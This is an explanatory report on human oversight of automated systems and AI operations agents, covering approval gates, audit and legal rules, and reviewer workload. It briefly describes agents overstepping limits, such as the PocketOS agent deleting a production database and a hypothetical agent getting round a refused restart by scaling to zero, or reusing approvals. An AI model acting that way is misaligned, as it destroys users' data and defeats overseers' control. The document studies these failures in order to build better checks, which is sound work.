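Some automatic systems take drastic action without human approval, often when nobody knows what is wrong. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except late in the day, and stop for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A nuclear reactor's protection system trips the reactor, inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction, when a measurement such as power or coolant pressure crosses a limit.

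Power grids disconnect some customers when demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the alternating current drops too far. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost output from a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm at almost the same time, and the grid's automatic protection cut off about a million customers. If disconnecting them had required a person's approval, the frequency might have kept falling until more power stations disconnected to avoid damage, which could have caused a much larger blackout.

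A sudden fall in share prices can come from bad news, panic or a faulty trading program. The exchange doesn't need to know which before it pauses trading, because a short pause is acceptable in each case. Engineers design a protective action to suit every explanation, so nobody has to identify the cause first.

An automatic action is justified if engineers have fixed its trigger in advance, it leads to a known safe state, and the harm it can do is limited. An exchange, for example, halts trading when prices move by a published percentage, leaves existing shareholdings unchanged and reopens after 15 minutes. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

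China introduced trading halts in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. Because the two triggers were so close together, investors had good reason to sell before the second one stopped trading.

A safe state may also need upkeep. A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops and has to be cooled. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. GitHub's failover in 2018 never had a safe state, because each coast could end up with changes that the other didn't have. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the automatic failover wasn't limited tightly enough, so it could remove too much working equipment.

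Recovery needs testing as well. During the British power cut, some trains around London shut down automatically when the frequency dropped. Drivers could not restart some of them without a technician, so passengers were stuck long after the power returned.

An agent's repair is usually less predictable, because the agent chooses it during the incident. But an operator can prepare protective actions in advance. When a service is overloaded, for example, the operator might let the agent turn away up to 10% of new requests for ten minutes but require approval for any other change. AWS recommends blocking an operation when no reviewer answers in time, but for a protective action, it may be safer to go ahead.

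### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic way to stop its router, a program that sent customers' orders to the market. While processing 212 small orders, the router sent out millions of orders over 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. These resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

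Knight had changed the router's software, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of its eight servers, and nobody checked. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the old code had once included a function that stopped it from sending orders when the customer's order was filled. Knight had moved that function and never retested the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

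Staff could have known about the problem before trading began. The SEC found that by then a group of employees had received 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, as Mondaq notes.

After trading started, Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working properly, so the old code on those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

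Trouble after a release can come from the new code or from a server that never received it. Rolling back the release is often a sensible first step, but it helps only when the new code is at fault. The signal was therefore ambiguous for Knight's staff, and having people in charge did not prevent the wrong choice.

Stopping the router would have been right under both explanations. Another program could have triggered the stop when the router had traded more shares than customers had ordered, without identifying the cause. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally among the necessary safeguards. A stop would have delayed the remaining customer orders, but that harm was small compared with losing $10 million a minute.

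### Exceptions to the bars

Broad restrictions can lead staff to weaken them. An engineer who has approved forty harmless restarts will look for a way to stop the approval requests, perhaps by exempting all restarts or by giving the agent the engineer's own credentials. The agent may then have more freedom than it would have had under a narrower rule.

AWS accepts much of this objection. Its guidance warns that reviewers who must approve every action start approving without thought, and it lets them grant standing permission for a specific pattern of operation so that later requests can proceed. Standing permissions are safest when they are narrow. Permission to restart prod-api once a night until the end of the month affects one service for a limited time, whereas permission to restart anything at a company with 200 services also covers the payment system and any service added later. AWS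 says that operators should not grant such blanket permissions at all, and that standing permissions for riskier operations should be either prohibited or regularly renewed.

The operator can also reduce requests for exceptions by keeping the list of forbidden actions short and offering a safe alternative to each. Railway's customers have automatic programs that legitimately delete storage, and many customers would have asked for exemptions from a complete ban. A 48-hour delay lets those programs carry on as before and gives someone like Crane two days to notice a mistake. If staff keep asking for exceptions to the same ban, the operator should check whether it covers too much. A ban on the agent deleting PocketOS's production database would probably have led to few requests, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent ever needed to delete it.

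## What counts as a human check, in practice and in law

An approval counts as a human check only if the reviewer examines the action, has the authority, evidence, time and competence to refuse it, and can stop it by refusing. Pressing Approve is not enough, because a person can do that without looking at the evidence. If any condition is missing, the action may still turn out well, but the organisation has no reason to think the reviewer made it safer.

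### The conditions of a check

Reviewers need the authority to refuse an action without proving the agent wrong. When a signal is ambiguous, nobody can prove that yet, so a company that accepts a refusal only with a better diagnosis will let doubtful actions through. Reviewers may also have this authority only on paper, for example if a manager complains every time an engineer delays a repair.

The evidence has to include something other than the agent's own summary. In Microsoft's example, everything the agent shows the engineer could also be true during a surge of users, when a restart would be wrong. The engineer doesn't have to repeat the whole investigation. It may be enough to check one measurement that the agent did not select and that would look different if the agent were wrong, which in this case is the count of incoming requests.

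Reviewers also need to see the exact command and what it will affect. If the agent at PocketOS had asked Crane for permission to delete an unused staging volume, he might well have agreed. He probably would not have agreed if the request had included the hosting provider's list of the services that used the volume.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the action and on how many other requests are waiting. A gate that approves automatically after 10 minutes without a reply provides no human check if the engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and look. Whether a reviewer is competent also depends on the action. An engineer who can judge a database failover may not know whether a payment service can safely restart during a sale.

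Finally, a refusal has to block the action however the agent tries to carry it out. If an engineer refuses a restart, an agent could get the same result by reducing the number of running copies to zero and then raising it again. The gate therefore has to cover equivalent commands and operate outside the agent. A written policy cannot block a command. Bilal and colleagues make the same point about the "agent card", a document that can describe an agent's obligations but doesn't enforce them.

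### Notification, accountability and stop buttons

A notification sent after the AI has acted, like the reports Azure SRE Agent sends in autonomous mode, is not a check. The engineer can learn from it but can't prevent the action it describes, such as a restart.

Making someone answerable for the result, as Amazon has proposed, is also different from a check, because an engineer can be answerable for a restart that happened while they were asleep. Accountability may encourage care, but it doesn't give the person more time or evidence.

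A stop button helps only if somebody is watching and the action lasts long enough to interrupt. Knight Capital's router sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes, so a stop button could have prevented most of the loss. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so to stop it Crane would have had to be watching the screen already and recognise the danger almost immediately.

### Bulk approvals, changed plans and late reviews

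Suppose an agent lists 200 actions and an engineer approves them all with one click. If they are the same restart on 200 identical servers, the engineer can check the command, the list of servers and the pace of the restarts, and that is a check of all 200. If they are deletions of 200 different storage volumes, five minutes allows only 1.5 seconds for each. The engineer could open a random sample of 20 instead. But if four of the 200 deletions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

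$$\frac{\binom{196}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 0.65$$

Finding no errors in a sample of the deletions is good evidence that most of the list is right. But the 180 deletions nobody opened are still unchecked, and the sample does little to rule out a disastrous one among them.

An agent that departs from an approved plan and substitutes an action of its own is acting without a check. In Takayama's first test, the repair stopped when the plan proved unworkable. Repairs seldom go exactly as expected, so asking again after every small deviation would be tiresome. The reviewer can instead approve limits, such as restarting up to three servers, one at a time, and stopping if errors rise. Software outside the agent can compare each command with those limits.

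An approval can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint paper by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker can then exploit an old decision to allow access. Old approvals can also cause problems without an attacker. If an engineer approves a restart at 3:50 because traffic is low, traffic may have risen by the time the agent carries it out at 4:30. An approval should therefore expire, or depend on a fresh check of whatever the reviewer relied on.

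Engineers often approve the work of agents they launched themselves. If the engineer asked only for a repair and the agent chose the restart, the engineer's approval can be a real check on the agent. If the engineer ordered that exact restart, approving it just repeats the order. Approval is a much weaker check on the engineer's own mistakes. Grigorev's automation destroyed his live website because of a setup mistake on his own laptop. If he had reviewed the command first, he might have approved it on the same false assumption, and only a second person would have been likely to question it.

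Review after an action can count as a human check if the action is not yet final. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a person who reviews a deletion within that time can still reverse it. The delay counts as a check only if someone does review the deletion in that time. A company that reviews deletions at 9 a.m. on Monday will be too late to restore anything its agent deleted before 9 a.m. on Saturday. Even a timely review protects only the data. Any service that needs the volume is down until someone restores it, and nobody reviewed that interruption before it happened.

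### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out human oversight requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions and interpret their output. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar control.

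One clause requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This requirement is fairly modest, and a provider might try to meet it with a warning on the approval screen, even though an engineer with forty requests waiting would still have no time to examine them. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

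Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. This requirement is close to a human check as defined here, but it doesn't apply to running servers.

Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes critical digital infrastructure, but only for AI systems used as "safety components". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, interpret this category narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to prevent harm to people or property, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified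 as critical. Cloud and data-centre companies can be identified as critical, but most of the software they run does not directly protect physical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies, for example, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. An agent that restarts prod-api would therefore almost certainly not be high-risk. An agent that controlled a data centre's cooling might be, if overheating could cause a fire.

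The boundary is not always so clear, because the same product could easily fit both a high-risk description and an exempt one. On the same page, the Commission classes a system that detects anomalies in a power grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns. It exempts a system that detects them for a human operator to check, because that system only adds to the operator's information.

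According to the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a company can't change its class by adding an approval button. Human oversight is a duty that applies because the system is high-risk. A company also can't avoid the class by splitting an agent into parts that look harmless, since the Commission would assess the parts together if they serve one high-risk purpose.

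Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already in use before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

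### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. In 2018, European data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

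The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in December 2023. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay loans, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

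The judgment does not cover production operations, but its reasoning is useful there. If engineers press Approve whatever the agent recommends, the agent has in effect made the decision. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show this. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its proposals.

Britain wrote a similar idea into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations that say which cases qualify. The right to obtain human intervention later is a separate safeguard, so a company can't use an appeals desk to show that a person took part in the original decision.

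The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approval gate that an engineer clicks through without reading would pass this test, because the engineer could have rejected the decision, but it should fail the "meaningful" test. The Act also lets the police drop some safeguards for their decisions, for reasons such as national security, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. This review can come after the decision, much as an operator might accept a later review during Railway's 48 hours.

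Britain's new rules on automated decision-making took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulator sees the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a right to challenge decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* tells employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Many organisations seem to fall short of this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful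 human involvement inconsistently.

Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the British rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the effect is significant and no human is meaningfully involved. Most cloud operations don't involve decisions about a person, so these rules don't cover them. The table applies the EU and British rules to some examples. Except for the fire alarms, the classifications follow from the general tests, not from rulings on these cases.

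| Action by an AI system | High-risk under the EU draft? | Significant decision about a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a payment server | No | No |
| Move traffic to another data centre | No | No |
| Delete storage that looks unused | No | No |
| Control fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes, if the operator is on the critical list | No |
| Close a self-employed customer's account after a fraud alert | No | Possibly |

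A deletion like the one at PocketOS can still have legal consequences. The GDPR treats the accidental loss of personal data as a security breach and requires companies to protect such data and be able to restore it. But a company could meet these duties without anyone reviewing the agent's commands.

### What auditors ask for

For most production systems, the rules that come closest to requiring a human check are the ones auditors apply to changes. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors therefore look at who can change the systems behind the accounts and whether somebody authorised each change. SOC 2, a widely used audit report on service companies, includes a criterion that the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its infrastructure, data and software. The payment-card industry's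 security standard also calls for documented approval by authorised people and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails.

Many of these rules also involve separation of duties, which means nobody can approve their own change. EU rules for banks and other financial firms, in force since January 2025, require the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. If the newspaper's account of the December 2025 outage is right, AWS had no such control over the engineers working with Kiro.

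A change written by an agent can formally satisfy this separation without a second person having checked it. If a developer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, the log lists the agent as author and the developer as reviewer, but only one person took part. The cyber-security agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity. This is sensible for tracing what an agent did, but it makes such a log look even more like the work of two parties. To keep author and reviewer separate, the company has to count whoever launched the agent as an author of the change.

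Audit rules also leave gaps where operations agents do most of their work. Many companies don't treat a restart as a change, because the program and its settings are the same afterwards. They often approve routine changes in advance as a class, so an agent can make them under a standing permission. In an emergency, the EU's financial rules let a firm assess and approve a change after making it. An agent's response to an incident at 3:47 a.m. is likely to fall into one of these three groups.

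An auditor usually tests whether an approval exists. The auditor may pick 25 changes from the past year and check each for an authorised name and an approval date before the release. Those records are a good sign that the company followed its procedure, but they don't show whether any of the reviewers opened the evidence.

### Advice from cyber-security agencies

The six agencies' guidance goes further than the audit rules, although it is advice and not law. The agencies ask operators to require human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should be held until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

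The agencies also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer. Operators can't count on an agent to recognise when it is uncertain, so the fixed list of actions that need approval is the more dependable recommendation. But the list is rather broad, because requiring approval for every system reset would include restarting one of twenty identical web servers.

The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They don't present agreement among agents as a human check, and agents that share misleading evidence may all be wrong.

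The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most repairs to a payment service. Yet much of their guidance covers high-impact actions, presumably because they expect companies to use agents for these anyway. Companies will have to resolve this tension themselves. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

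### When the reviewer takes the blame

The agencies also want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company that built it.

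One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean the valve had closed, and they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel was misleading. An engineer whose screen shows only an agent's report of success is in a similar position.

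Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment. An engineer who handles only the cases that an agent can't may similarly lose practice.

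Blaming the reviewer is unfair when the reviewer had no real control, and it also makes the next accident more likely. If an investigation ends by blaming the engineer who pressed Approve, the company has little reason to add the request count to the approval screen or reduce the number of requests. Amazon blamed user error for the December outage, but it also changed its own procedure afterwards by making peer review mandatory.

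Elish's cases show that people with little control can be blamed, but not how often this happens, and some overseers are careless. A company that never held its reviewers responsible would also give them less reason to read what they approve. A fair way to divide the blame is by how well the conditions of a human check were met. An engineer who approved a bad restart without looking deserves a good share of the blame if they had the request count on the screen, ten quiet minutes and the power to refuse. If the engineer had only the agent's summary and forty other requests to answer, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the gate.

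## Where to place review in an automated pipeline

Whoever sets up a gate also chooses when an engineer reviews the agent's work. The engineer can review the agent's permissions before any incident, its plan, each command, a finished set of changes, the first results of a gradual release, or the outcome. Later reviews give the engineer more information but less chance to prevent harm, and once the outcome is known, the harm may be impossible to undo.

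| Review point | What the reviewer can see | What a refusal can still stop | Delay during an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The task, tools and permissions | Whole kinds of action | None |
| At the plan | The diagnosis and intended steps | Every change | One wait |
| At each action | The exact command and current state | That command and later ones | One wait per command |
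| At a batch of changes | The finished edits and test results | Everything in the batch | Minutes to days |
| During a staged release | Real effects on a small share of users | The spread to everyone else | The length of each stage |
| After execution | The full result | Repeats, and harm that someone can undo | None before the action |

### What the reviewer knows at each point

Before the agent starts, a reviewer decides what it may do. Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access is a check of this kind. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal-services company LegalZoom, describes a stricter check, in which the company's support agent has a tool for proposing changes to customer records but no tool for making them. A reviewer at this stage can permanently rule out deletions but can't know whether a particular restart will be right months later.

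A plan gives the reviewer something specific to disagree with. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how AWS DevOps Agent investigates blocked network traffic and presents a repair plan for review. The cause may be a list of forbidden domains, the priority of the firewall's rules, or traffic that leaves and returns by different routes. Each needs a different fix, so an engineer who suspects the routing can stop a plan to edit the rules before the agent changes anything. But if the plan's second step depends on the result of the first, the engineer has to approve the second step before the agent has worked it out.

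Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, compares seven points where software could interrupt an agent and considers the plan the most powerful, partly because all the steps are visible together. Steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent might take one of two database copies offline for repair and then restart the other, briefly leaving customers with neither. Someone would have to see both steps to notice the problem.

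In Tallam's design, the last chance to stop a command without compensation (a further action to make up for the harm) is when it leaves the agent. Most existing systems check commands at that point because that is where the agent calls its tools. A reviewer there sees the exact target and the latest state of the system, but is interrupted often. After a year of running agents in production, Microsoft concluded that a person who must approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time". It reserves human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Anthropic offers an automated reviewer for its coding agent's commands, but still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

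When an agent writes code, engineers usually review it as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague can examine and merge. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert as far as an open pull request without routine human involvement, so the edits may be the first thing a person sees. The reviewer can read the edits together and run tests, but well-written edits can still follow from a wrong diagnosis. LegalZoom found that an agent with access to only one code repository would patch the service it could see when the fault was in another. An engineer who read only those edits might well have approved them, so a pull request for a repair should include the diagnosis.

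In a staged release, reviewers can compare the changed part of the system with the rest. How soon they can trust the comparison depends on how often the fault shows. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ requests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a new version fails on one request in 1,000, the canary has to handle about 3,000 requests before the chance of missing the fault falls to 5%. On a quiet service, that could take all night. In the meantime, the customers whose requests go to the canary bear any harm.

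If a reviewer rejects an action after it has run, the rejection affects only what happens next. Tallam's version of rollback needs a record of every step since a checkpoint and an action that reverses each one. For example, a refund reverses a payment, but the customer has already seen the charge.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic, which published these figures in August 2026, thinks users examine plans more closely. It sees the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve permission requests by reflex.

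That is plausible, because a plan interrupts the user once and is written for a person to read. But the figures would also fit if users read both equally carefully. A plan has many steps, and a user may reject all of it because of one. If each step had a 3% chance of being objectionable, independently of the others, a plan with 16 steps would contain at least one such step 39% of the time:

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

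Users may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer a different design. Commands often come after the user has approved a plan, when the worst ideas have already been turned down. Most commands may be safe, in which case a 3% rejection rate would be about right.

A researcher could settle the question by putting the same harmful step into some plans and some single requests, then comparing how often people refuse it. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did this only for single requests. Also, its users were writing code, and engineers repairing a live service at night may behave differently.

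The figures are still a good reason to put the main review at the plan, since one careful reading takes less of a person's time than 16 interruptions. But the operator can't remove the gate on risky commands, because an agent may depart from its plan and the system may change while the agent works.

### Run modes in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent needs a person's approval to act in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan has its own mode setting, and new plans start in Autonomous mode.

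Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a response plan left on its default setting lets the agent act without approval, even though the agent's general settings still show Review. Operators should check the mode of each response plan, because nobody will receive an approval request that would reveal the problem.

Review mode also doesn't cover every action. The agent asks before it runs a command in Azure or Kubernetes, but it can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. Customers can add separate rules for these tools. An email that wrongly tells customers their data is lost can't be taken back and could do more harm than a restart.

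According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent that lacks the permissions for a change asks a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. The person may consider only whether the agent should have access, not whether the change is a good idea, so an operator shouldn't count a grant of access as a review of the action.

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous where they always approve them. That is sensible for frequent, harmless repairs, but the trial is too short for rare ones. If the agent proposes ten restarts in four weeks and all ten turn out well, we can say with the usual 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 74%. Ten approvals without follow-up are weaker evidence, because they record only what the reviewers thought at the time.

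### The Kiro team's triage agent

The Kiro team at AWS places human review between diagnosis and repair. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a new agent session, which investigates with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts and posts its findings on the ticket. According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, and the rest can be sent to a person for approval. In an investigation with 200 calls, that would be about six.

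An agent that mostly reads data rarely needs a reviewer, but the share of reads among its actions is a poor measure of risk, because one wrong deletion among 1,000 reads can destroy a database.

In the Sunday-morning incident, the diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with each claim linked to the query that produced it. The agent had left two causes open, so the on-call engineer had to choose between "file the escalation" and "address the production bug".

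Choosing between two actions tests an engineer's attention better than pressing Approve, because the engineer has to know how the two causes differ to choose sensibly. Someone in a hurry could still pick the first action listed.

Letting the agent read freely also helps keep the engineer from deciding too early. In another case, an alarm seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across an entire AI model. The agent matched each error to the part of the service that handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two parts. An engineer who received the alarm immediately might have asked for more capacity everywhere.

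Somarouthu, who works on the product, picked the examples and doesn't report how often the agent's diagnoses were wrong. The arrangement also suits faults that leave time for fifteen minutes of reading. If a disk will be full in ten minutes, the engineer should get the alert immediately and investigate alongside the agent.

### What an approval request should contain

Microsoft's sample request for Azure SRE Agent names the service, gives high memory use as the cause, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The request is clear and quick to read, but it offers the engineer no other explanation to consider.

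Take an ambiguous alert at an online shop. At 3:12 a.m., 8% of card payments start to fail, seven minutes after version 4.2 of the payment service went live. Either the new version has a bug, which calls for a rollback, or the outside company that processes the cards has a fault, which calls for a switch to a backup processor. A needless rollback would remove a security fix, and a needless switch might charge some customers twice. A sound request could look like this:

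| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanations | A bug in version 4.2, or a fault at the card processor |
| Evidence for a bug | Failures began seven minutes after the release |
| Evidence for a processor fault | The processor has reported slow responses since 3:10 |
| Exact action | Return server pay-07 from version 4.2 to version 4.1 |
| Blast radius | One of 20 servers, with 5% of payments; no security fix on that server |
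| Way back | Reinstall version 4.2, which takes two minutes |
| Deadline | 3:50 a.m. |
| If nobody answers | Call the second engineer at 3:37; after 3:50, change nothing and keep investigating |

Each explanation needs its own evidence, because an agent that has settled on a bug as the cause may list only facts that support it. The 8% failure rate isn't in either row because it fits both explanations equally well. LegalZoom's incident agent also has to list what is still unknown. The company relies on that list to stop engineers from thoughtlessly approving fixes labelled "speculative".

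The engineer should be able to open the data behind each claim, as the Kiro team's engineers can. A program outside the agent should fill in the exact action and the blast radius, because an agent that has mistaken a production server for a test server will repeat the mistake when it describes the blast radius.

The reviewer may also want to do something other than approve or reject the request. In Tallam's design, a person can let the agent continue with fewer permissions or change the action before it runs. If an agent asked to roll back all 20 servers at once, an engineer could let it change only pay-07. That is often the best answer to a doubtful request, because the engineer learns something without risking much.

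### One approval for one command

An engineer who approves a rollback of pay-07 has looked at one server at one moment. If the agent reused that approval for pay-08, or for pay-07 the following night, it would make a change that nobody had considered.

Podala Narasimha proposes enforcing this with a gateway outside the agent. The gateway holds the command and shows the reviewer its exact details, who asked for it and why, and a preview of what it would change. When the reviewer approves, the gateway ties the approval to a hash of the command, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. If the agent then sends a command for pay-08, the hash won't match and the gateway will refuse it. The approval also expires after a set time.

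The hash fixes the wording of a command, but the same words can have a different effect later. For example, "delete the oldest backup" refers to a different backup after each deletion, so the request should name the target by an identifier that never changes. The gateway should also accept each approval only once, or an agent could repeat an approved restart until the approval expired.

LegalZoom also checks the state of the system. When someone approves a change to a customer record, the software rereads the record, compares it with the values the agent expected, and rejects the change if another person has edited the record in the meantime. For the payment service, a similar check could confirm that pay-07 still runs version 4.2 and that payments are still failing. If the fault has cleared by itself, the rollback is no longer necessary and someone should look again.

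At LegalZoom, only members of an authorised group can approve changes. In a stricter version of the process, the approver also can't be the person who proposed the change. The company admits that this rule is hard to follow when few engineers are on call.

### When nobody answers

The operator has to set the approval deadline by working backwards from the moment when waiting becomes harmful. If a disk will be full at 4:10 and freeing space takes five minutes, an approval after 4:05 comes too late. The first engineer's deadline has to be earlier, perhaps 3:55, so that a second engineer has ten minutes to wake up and look.

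If the second engineer doesn't answer either, the agent should do whatever the operator decided in advance for that kind of action. A request to make a repair based on an uncertain diagnosis should lapse, because silence gives the agent no new reason to think the repair is right. A protective action can still go ahead. In Tallam's design, an action can wait for a condition until a deadline, after which the system reassesses the case and may pass it to a person. The agent should never be able to treat a lapsed request as an approval.

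LegalZoom is more cautious and makes its incident agent read-only by default in fully autonomous modes, because it can't rely on an approval request reaching someone at the right moment. The agent can still investigate and draft a code change. This makes repairs slower, but a company without a dependable on-call engineer couldn't count on a person to check them anyway.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

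A gate also fails if the reviewer has too many requests to answer in time. Suppose one reviewer can handle $\mu = 10$ requests an hour, or one every six minutes on average. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, review times also vary randomly (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and the reviewer takes requests in order. Queueing theory then gives the average turnaround in hours, from a request's arrival to the answer:

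$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The chance of an answer within $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$, so the operator can also calculate what share of requests would meet a 15-minute deadline.

| Requests an hour | Average turnaround | Answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 minutes | 89% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 71% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 39% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 22% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 12% |

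At 8 requests an hour, most requests miss the deadline even though the reviewer is free for a fifth of the time. This happens because requests arrive in clusters by chance, and a reviewer who is idle at two o'clock can't use that time to clear a cluster at three. At 10 or more an hour, the average queue keeps growing.

Turnaround can determine whether a gate is worth having. In the earlier example of a payment service that loses $300 a minute, review by a perfect reviewer paid for itself if the wait was under about 33 minutes. The gate would therefore save a little money at 8 requests an hour but lose about $8,000 per request at 9.

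The formula gives a long-run average. At 9.5 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty takes days to reach that average, so the average on a single night shift would usually be under two hours. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is too optimistic for incidents. One broken database can set off alerts in ten services within a minute, each with its own agent requesting a repair. At LegalZoom, repeated investigations of a single incident produced conflicting reports and duplicate pull requests. The Kiro team uses a shared record so that ten agents investigating the same incident file one ticket with the team responsible.

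Two reviewers sharing a queue of 9.5 requests an hour would answer in about eight minutes on average, compared with two hours for one reviewer. If the single reviewer spent three minutes on each request instead of six, the average would fall to just under six minutes. Response-time statistics would show this as an improvement, although the reviewer might have saved the time by no longer reading the evidence.

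*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the queueing model, doubling the load from 4.75 to 9.5 requests an hour lengthens the average turnaround from 11 minutes to two hours.

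The company mostly avoided such a queue by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. By these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

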